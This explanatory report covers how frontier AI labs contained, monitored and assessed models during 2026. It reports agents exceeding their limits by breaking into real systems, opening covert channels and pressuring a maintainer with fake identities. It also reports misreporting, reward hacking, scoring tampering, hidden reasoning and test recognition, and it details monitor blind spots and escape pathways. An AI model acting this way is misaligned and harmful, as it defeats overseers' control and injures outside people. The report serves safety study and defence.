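Labs remove safeguards for some tests, as OpenAI did when it measured how well its models could hack. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), hacking tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even rare behaviour is likely to occur. If a model oversteps its limits in one run out of 10,000 on average, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 runs.

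Research can also involve far more copies of a model than customers normally use. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Nobody can check every action of 10,000 agents, or of a model that attempts huge numbers of tasks in training. OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage.

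Training can produce the behaviour that the lab wants to contain. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, and a model may learn to get them by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that allowed cheating. (An environment consists of a task, the computer system where the model attempts it and the program that scores it.) In later simulations, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, attacked simulated company systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

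### The incidents of 2026

Warning signs appeared weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Some of the agents found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had allowed neither. One team noticed both problems in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. Staff repaired the affected system, and the hacking tests resumed.

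Within days, the agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers on other companies' systems, and from July 10 they broke into Hugging Face. Most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would require more. They were wrong, so the attack did not improve their scores.

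OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the next day staff linked the activity to Hugging Face, which had publicly disclosed a break-in on July 16. Some agents had refused to take part and wrote that the activity was unethical. Their refusals suggest that alignment training had some effect, but a few willing agents among many can still cause an incident.

OpenAI later measured the effect of the missing safeguards. Giving the model the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. Customers would therefore have been much less likely than OpenAI's own researchers to see this behaviour.

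OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual hacking safeguards, had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Meta reported similar problems, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links both companies' incidents to tests conducted by Irregular, an AI security firm. In Anthropic's case, someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. Claude had been told it had no internet access, and in one test the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, but it also found them willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow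 task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had opened the internet connection on purpose so that agents could download tools. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

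AISI learned of this on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had started on July 25, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. It is now adding one, and its evaluators must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

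OpenAI noticed its next serious incident much sooner. On September 20, an agent in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused its most advanced work, added blocks in two independent layers and decided to train a new model rather than continue with that one.

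OpenAI took more than a week to notice the problem in July and a quarter of an hour in September. The two times are not strictly comparable, because the September breach was much simpler. In September, the delay was in stopping the run after the problem had been noticed.

### Training without the internet

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and isolates them with three barriers, as 日本時事新聞 reported. A sandbox limits what a model's programs can do. Those programs run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates them from the real one. Network controls at the edge of the system cut the whole group of computers off from the internet.

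Separate networks limit the damage when a barrier fails. OpenAI designed its new controls so that taking over one job or supporting service does not give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. The company also removed potentially vulnerable services that many jobs had shared, because a shared service can connect agents that are supposed to work separately.

Labs have also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when nobody needs them. An agent that takes over an account gains whatever permissions the account has at that moment. If engineers instead receive permissions for a single task and lose them afterwards, most stolen accounts are of little use. Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic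 by default.

OpenAI continuously tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models attack them. In October 2026 it reported that these models had found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better to find such weaknesses in a supervised test than in another incident, but their number is a good reason not to rely on isolation alone, since the next model may find one that current models missed.

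Some kinds of training are harder offline. A model learns to search the web by practising, so a lab without a live connection has to supply stored pages or simulated sites, which soon go out of date. It also has to check and then copy in the software that the model's tasks require. The training is somewhat less realistic, but the lab knows that the model's mistakes will affect only copies.

Isolation has to work at outside evaluators' sites too. Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a common procedure:

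1. The evaluator checks before each evaluation that the test environment has no outside connection except the one to the model.
2. Under close supervision, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
3. The evaluator confirms that every task has a solution, because agents are more likely to go out of bounds when a task is impossible.
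4. The prompt sets out which targets and actions are allowed.
5. A monitor that knows these limits watches the run, ends it if the model crosses them and alerts a person.

Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase the limits in the prompt as instructions. If the prompt says the model has no internet access but someone accidentally leaves a connection open, the false statement may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet would still apply.

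### Monitoring in stages

A monitor can examine a model's actions, the activity inside its network, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. Thorough examination of everything would cost too much, so OpenAI uses a cheap check on all monitored activity and reserves the expensive ones for whatever looks suspicious. The process has three main stages:

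1. **Automated screening.** Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. **Closer automated review.** More capable AI systems examine the flagged activity, including the model's reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
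3. **A human decision.** If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who decide whether to pause the activity.

By the end of October, OpenAI had split the closer automated review into three layers, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). First a model reviews what the screening flags, then an AI agent investigates further, and a longer automated investigation can follow before people respond.

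OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false. The evidence is often unclear at first, so without this default, staff reluctant to interrupt an expensive run could keep investigating while the model carried on.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used to produce the monitored output, though the figure varies considerably between kinds of work. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot calculate how much computing the monitoring uses overall.

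Anthropic has built a monitor for its own tests that acts without waiting for human review. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking first is sensible because a false alarm wastes only one test run, which the lab can repeat. Stopping a large training run by mistake is more expensive, which is one reason to have people check the alert first in that case.

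Anthropic also plans to log and analyse all critical development work. Complete records would help the company reconstruct an incident. They might also reveal slow patterns, such as an agent gaining a little more access each week without doing anything alarming in any single session.

### Worked example: a million sessions

One stage of monitoring is rarely enough. Suppose a lab's models complete a million sessions, ten of which are harmful, and automated screening catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The nine true alarms would then be mixed in with about 1,000 false ones.

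The screening correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions, but a flagged session has less than a 1% chance of being harmful because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one. At 15 minutes per alert, checking all 1,009 alerts would take one person about 252 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

If the lab adds a closer automated review that dismisses 99% of the false alarms but also one of the nine true ones, people see about 18 alerts, eight of them true, and can check them all in four and a half hours. The closer review examines only about one session in a thousand, so the lab can use far more computing per session than it does for screening.

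However, the system now misses two harmful sessions instead of one. The closer review cannot recover the session that the screening missed, because it checks only flagged sessions. The lab can partly make up for this by making the screening more sensitive. Suppose the screening then catches all ten harmful sessions but wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 10,000. If the closer review performs as well as before, it will correctly flag about nine harmful sessions and wrongly flag about 100 others.

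| Method | Alerts that people check | Harmful sessions among them | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | About 1,009 | 9 | About 252 hours |
| Screening and closer review | About 18 | 8 | About 4.5 hours |
| More sensitive screening and closer review | About 109 | About 9 | About 27 hours |

With these numbers, the most sensitive system finds as many harmful sessions as screening alone and takes about a ninth of the human work. A real lab does not know how many harmful sessions it has missed, so it has to estimate the number by planting known examples or by examining a random sample of sessions that no monitor flagged. A random sample will rarely contain an event that happens once in 100,000 sessions.

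### From an alert to a halt

A lab may run many research programs at once, and some will lack a reliable stop command. OpenAI has therefore built a central system that tracks all research jobs that produce model output and can stop any of them. Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

The halt works on the servers that generate the output, so it does not depend on an individual researcher's code. Those servers check whether a job still has permission to run, but they store the answer briefly, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

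Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. Otherwise, an agent or intruder could escape control by disabling it. The drawback is that a fault in Control Room can interrupt harmless research.

The 35 seconds are a small part of the response time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and responders then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a harmful run could continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the procedure. In September, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert, although OpenAI had announced the 30-minute limit for responders a month earlier. If that alert was in the highest category, the run should have ended about two hours sooner under that limit.

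The lab can save most of that time by letting the system stop a run when the evidence is clear. OpenAI's monitoring now stops a research job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet. A model that is supposed to be offline has no legitimate reason to do this, so a false alarm would do much less harm than a delay. For less obvious cases, OpenAI has written clearer rules on which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. Such rules might have helped in May, when the people who needed to know had not seen the warning signs that one team had noticed.

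### Gaps, tired reviewers and privacy

Monitoring can only catch problems in the activity it covers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have left some activity unmonitored. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the break-in began. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it largely missed tests at outside companies. In 2026, outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since widened its coverage.

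OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but probably somewhat optimistic as a guide to the next incident, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitor better at spotting this particular behaviour. OpenAI also replayed earlier failures by a long-running model and found that its rebuilt monitoring caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. The same caution applies to that result, because the engineers knew what kind of failure they were looking for, which they won't when a new kind occurs.

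Human reviewers make mistakes too, especially when most alerts are false. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged faulty ones, but reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the warnings and left the environments in use. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A lab can also measure how often reviewers miss real problems by secretly adding known bad cases to their queue.

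After a large incident, there is too much evidence for people to read. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, investigated the July break-in using about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR's small team relied on AI to analyse the transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 in credits. The team still had doubts about whether the AI accurately reported what the agents had done. A lab that uses one of its own models as a monitor also runs the risk that a monitor built from the same model as the one it watches will share its faults.

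Thorough monitoring also intrudes on people's privacy. Employees who work with a model may type in unfinished ideas, complaints about a manager or details of a colleague's illness, and the logs record all of it. The lab can have automated systems read the logs and show people only the flagged parts. It can also record who opens the logs and delete them after a fixed time. If it deletes them too early, however, an investigator who discovers a problem in July may lack the records needed from May. The logs also contain research ideas that a competitor would like to steal, so the lab has to protect the logs nearly as carefully as the research itself.

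### Training against the monitor

A lab that finds signs of cheating in a model's chain of thought may want to penalize them in training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that doing this did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intentions. The penalty applies only to what the monitor detects, so a model can avoid it by behaving well or by cheating without writing about it. If cheating still earns a higher score, training favours hidden cheating.

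When a monitor raises an alert, the lab can find and repair the cause. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training a model called Mythos Preview. It discarded three days of training, changed the faulty environments and resumed from a version of the model that had not yet learned the behaviour. This removed the reward for cheating without training the model to get past the monitor.

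A lab can easily train against a monitor by accident. Anthropic tries hard to avoid training on the model's chain of thought, but it found that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to do so. Even a monitor that only stops bad runs can teach the model to evade it, because if stopped runs earn no reward, the model is rewarded only for runs the monitor doesn't stop. Anthropic therefore modified its new escape monitor before using it in training, so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

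Training can still favour models that evade the monitor, even if the monitor never affects the reward directly. A lab that keeps changing its training until the alerts stop may have produced a well-behaved model, or one whose misbehaviour the monitor can no longer detect. The lab can guard against this by keeping a separate monitor for a final check and not using it to guide training.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports on two indirect measures of this: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Models that are better at predicting text need written reasoning less, and reinforcement learning can give a model more control over it. Both measures are imperfect,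 but together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

That would weaken OpenAI's ability to monitor its models, which the company treats as a core part of its safety cases. OpenAI already evaluates this ability during training and before release. If the results get worse, a lab will have to rely more on monitoring the model's actions and internal activity, and on barriers that work even when nobody can tell what the model intends.

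## Testing the model and writing the safety case

Isolation and monitoring limit the harm a model can do while its developer studies it. Before giving the model more freedom, the developer has to find out how dangerous it is and whether the safeguards are strong enough. The developer first runs evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and then combines the results into an argument that other people can check.

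### From possible harms to a decision

OpenAI and Anthropic use different terms, but their procedures cover much the same steps:

1. Name the ways in which the model could cause a catastrophe.
2. Test whether the model has the abilities that each of them requires.
3. Test how the model tends to behave when it has a chance to do harm.
4. Describe the safeguards and check that they work.
5. Judge how much risk remains.
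6. Record who decides what to do about it.

A lab cannot test a model for everything, so it starts with possible harms. OpenAI gives its closest attention to areas of ability that meet five conditions. The ability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible route from it to the harm. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreparable. The areas that currently get this attention are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI is still studying others, such as nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown.

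When a lab tests a model's abilities, it wants the best performance the model can give, so it may switch off refusals, supply tools and allow many attempts. To test behaviour, it instead gives the model a situation and lets it choose what to do. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, for example, had frontier models work as autonomous agents in simulated high-stakes settings. In some cases the models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Case studies like these show that a failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

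A low score on an ability test is the most reassuring result, because a model that cannot design a weapon cannot design one for a criminal or on its own initiative. As models improve, low scores become rarer, and labs have to rely more on evidence about behaviour and safeguards, which are harder to measure.

At OpenAI, the internal group that recommends safeguards also approves the company's descriptions of possible harms. The same people therefore help decide both what to look for and what to do about the results.

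### Capability thresholds

Labs define capability thresholds in advance because a lab with a finished model and waiting customers will be tempted to play down the danger of the model's abilities.

OpenAI has two thresholds in each of its three areas: High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that could create an unprecedented one.

| Area | High | Critical |
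|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
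| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Anthropic has four thresholds, two of which concern weapons. A model crosses the threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and could then create a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

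Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings depends partly on how people use a model. It applies when an organization relies heavily on a model, gives it extensive access to sensitive systems, and could plausibly suffer sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The same model might cross the threshold inside an AI lab but not in an office where it only drafts letters.

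The remaining threshold, for automated research, can be crossed in either of two ways. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing and make their methods three times as efficient, which has the same effect as nine times the computing. At double speed they would make two years' progress in one, equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times the computing. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

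Even detailed definitions leave room for judgement. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic (2026) treated the model as having crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It called the second judgement much less clear. Anthropic also concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research by July 2026, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold.

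### Thresholds that apply before release

Some of these thresholds apply while the model is still inside the lab. OpenAI requires strong security during development for a model that reaches its High level in any of the three areas. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. A model with High cybersecurity ability also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because it might be able to disable the sandbox or monitoring that other precautions depend on.

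The rule for Critical models is stricter. OpenAI promised in 2025 to halt further development of such a model until it had specified which safeguards would be sufficient. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that it faced this possibility with Astra on August 7, 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it began rewriting its safety rules during that month's pause. A threshold can give a lab a reason to stop even if nobody has worked out the necessary safeguards. But the lab then has to write its rules while an expensive project waits, so it should work out the safeguards earlier, when no project is on hold.

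Anthropic's weapons thresholds concern harm by customers and by thieves, who could steal a model before its release. Its thresholds for misaligned systems and automated research matter as soon as staff rely on a model, because the model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic therefore also assesses important internal models, including one called Model 2 that it did not plan to release.

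### Safety cases and lists of controls

A lab uses thresholds to decide when it needs more protection, and a safety case to argue that it has enough for a stated use. To make this argument, the lab starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until it can support each one with evidence.

Suppose a lab wants to show that a coding agent will not sabotage the training of the next model. It might claim that the agent lacks the skill to do this unnoticed, that tests found no tendency to try, and that engineers review every change to the training code. The lab then has to support each claim. To support the last one, it could plant faulty changes and count how many the reviewers catch. The argument applies only to the stated use. If the lab later allows the agent to change code without review, it needs a new argument.

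Anthropic expects an early safety case about sabotage to be fairly simple and to depend heavily on what the model cannot do. As models become more capable, the developer will probably have to combine evidence about ability with evidence about honesty, access restrictions, code review and monitoring.

Labs have only recently begun to write safety cases for real models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed that summer, as practice for later obligations. It concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not entirely negligible. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how a team examined nine pathways to harm and wrote a couple of pages of argument about each. The team had practised on hypothetical future models, but working with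 a real deployment revealed many constraints, such as the need to establish exactly what security systems were in place.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, extend safety cases to reinforcement learning runs. A safety case for a training run is harder to write because it concerns a model that does not exist yet. The developer can test the latest saved version, but another week of training may change both its abilities and its behaviour. The argument therefore has to rely mostly on the sandbox, the monitoring and the ability to stop the run, and the developer has to revisit it as training continues.

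The main alternative is a fixed list of controls for each level of ability. Anthropic's earlier policy worked largely this way, with AI Safety Levels such as ASL-3. The company moved its recommendations for the industry away from these levels because it does not think anyone can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a future model is dangerous or which safeguards will make it safe. A list might require a control that no longer works and leave out one that has become essential. With a safety case, a developer can use any safeguards it likes if it can make a strong argument that they are sufficient. (Anthropic's decision to stop promising some safeguards regardless of what rivals do is a separate and more disputed change.)

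One drawback of flexibility, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A list of required controls also makes evasion easier to spot, since a lab either has a control or does not. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, a developer that wants to release a model also judges its own argument for doing so.

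A serious lapse at Anthropic shows why lists are still useful. The company uses automated filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on its contractors' 133 million conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its February 2026 Risk Report, so a sophisticated argument about weapons relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. A routine check that the filters covered all traffic might well have found the problem. A lab can use a list to confirm that its safeguards are running and a safety case to argue that they are enough.

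### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The 186-page August 2026 report describes the situation as of July 15. Its section on misalignment, which covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, is a good example of a safety case because it makes the steps of the argument unusually explicit.

Anthropic first had to name the ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on LessWrong, groups the company's eight pathways into pairs:

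| Aim | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Interfere with safety research | Make less than full effort across many projects; sabotage particular projects |
| Help future misaligned models | Hide back doors in code; poison the data used to train later models |
| Escape control | Copy itself to outside computers; keep running secretly on Anthropic's own computers |
| Do harm through other organizations | Undermine research at other AI developers; undermine decisions in major governments |

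The company then divided misalignment into kinds. Known misalignment is the sort it has already observed. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, affecting a model in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is a product of three quantities:

risk = likelihood of the misalignment × harm it would be expected to cause × chance that safeguards fail to prevent the harm

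Anthropic rated these quantities in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low (one rating with harm) | Low (one rating with likelihood) | Low |

Some misalignment is already known to exist, so the safety case for it depends on the harm being limited. Anthropic has seen models take actions they should not have, but it believes they were trying too hard to complete their tasks, and it has found no sign of secret aims.

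Pervasive misalignment is the worst case, and nearly all the reassurance about it comes from the "very low" likelihood. Anthropic did not rate the harm, and thinks its safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent it. It offers four arguments that the likelihood is very low:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment.
- When researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, its bad behaviour was easy to see.
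- A model is unlikely to have learned such behaviour without showing any of it during training.
- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of how the models behave, gave them many opportunities to reveal it.

The argument from deliberate training is probably the weakest. Researchers can show only that the misaligned models they produced were obviously misaligned, and a different process might produce a subtly misaligned one. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after the break-in at Hugging Face.

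It makes similar but weaker arguments about context-dependent misalignment, because tests may never create the situation that triggers the misalignment. It also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so.

The evidence about safeguards varies with the pathway. Anthropic argues that if the harm is reversible, a model would probably have to act many times, often where monitors could see it, and that the monitors would probably detect at least one action, after which staff could repair the damage. As an invented example, suppose a plan takes ten actions and monitoring has a 30% chance of catching each. If those chances are independent, the model completes the plan unnoticed only about 3% of the time. But if the model can tell where the monitors are, it can act elsewhere, and repeated actions no longer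 make it much easier to catch.

The damage may be irreversible if a model escapes control in either of the two ways, so Anthropic relies on stopping it before it causes harm. Anthropic considers a general lack of effort on safety work unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, though it admits such a lack of effort is inherently hard to detect. It also considers harm through customers' use less likely than harm inside the company, because customers use the models less and in more conservative ways.

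Most of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the company's oversight. A lack of evidence of misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little of it only if models are bad at hiding it. The argument need not be circular, because a lab can tell a model to hide something and measure how well it succeeds, but the test works only if the model makes a real effort. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

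The LessWrong essay calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy" and finds those about risks outside the main calculation the least satisfying. Anthropic's case that it has not missed an important pathway is largely that it has thought hard about the question. On deliberate sabotage, Anthropic argues that few people would have a motive to train a misaligned model and that they would struggle to avoid detection. That last argument is somewhat less comforting because ASL-3 security does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders.

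### Why the misalignment rating rose

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "very low". In June, it corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the more detailed assessment. In August, it raised the rating to "low". The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the increase to Anthropic's "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about models' behaviour in hacking tests.

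Those incidents are imperfect evidence about ordinary use, because the models were running without their usual hacking safeguards. But the incidents weaken the argument that Anthropic would notice misalignment quickly. In August, the company found a fourth case of unauthorized access, which had happened in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). When the company rated the risk "very low" in February, it did not yet know that the model had broken into a real system.

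Anthropic also reached its August rating before reviewing the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's later study, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. That is a high rate even for a test without safeguards, and the August assessment should have included it.

The other ratings changed too. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the company also raised its rating for non-novel weapons after learning of the gap in its filters, though not above "low". *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Substack, nevertheless treats the report as moderately good news because Anthropic disclosed mistakes it could have kept quiet. The commentary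 acknowledges that this conclusion assumes the company did not leave out the worst mistakes.

### Deployment Simulation

Tests such as those in the Risk Report usually put a model in invented situations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method that uses real ones. Researchers take a past conversation between a user and an older model, remove the older model's last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then search the new replies for unwanted behaviour and count how often it occurs, which gives a prediction of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI can compare the prediction with the model's behaviour.

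The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The company removed identifying information first. For GPT-5.4, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in advance, so that it could not adjust them later. For other models, it made the predictions after the fact.

The median error across all the predictions was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurred in 10 of every 100,000 cases, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

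TokenFeed's *OpenAI taught AI to fail in private before it fails in public* reports that the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, but OpenAI's article does not give that figure. The technical paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, gives more modest results for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of 11 cases, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change. It was also more accurate than tests with deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons. These results are good, but 11 and four cases are too few to show how reliable the method will be.

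The simulation can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. During the study period, OpenAI found one new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT, which it called calculator hacking. A model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The simulation would have exposed this behaviour before release.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and giving an untested model access to the real ones could be dangerous. OpenAI instead had another AI model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and gave it the relevant code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some information. A judge mistook the simulated sessions for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model had none of these resources. OpenAI used 120,000 of its employees'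 sessions with GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company.

A lab with a lead can therefore preview a new model without giving it to anyone, if an earlier model has had many users. Outside researchers lack those private conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, which is still accurate enough for outsiders to notice a large increase in bad behaviour.

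### Rare behaviour

Deployment Simulation works only for behaviour that is fairly common. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10 million conversations. A test with a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including an example. If customers then have 100 million conversations a day, the behaviour will occur about ten times daily.

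A test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a lab tests a random sample of a million conversations and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three in a million. That rate would be excellent for rude replies but could be far too high for helping someone make a biological weapon. The estimate also holds only if future use resembles past use, and people may use a more capable model for new purposes.

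To address this, OpenAI keeps using adversarial tests, in which people or other models try to provoke a particular failure. Testers can create a rare situation as often as they like, but they have to think of it first. OpenAI discovered the long-running model's failures only through internal use because its testers had not anticipated the situations that caused them.

### Models that recognize a test

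A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether sessions came from tests or real use. It labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. So simulation largely solves the problem for ordinary conversations.

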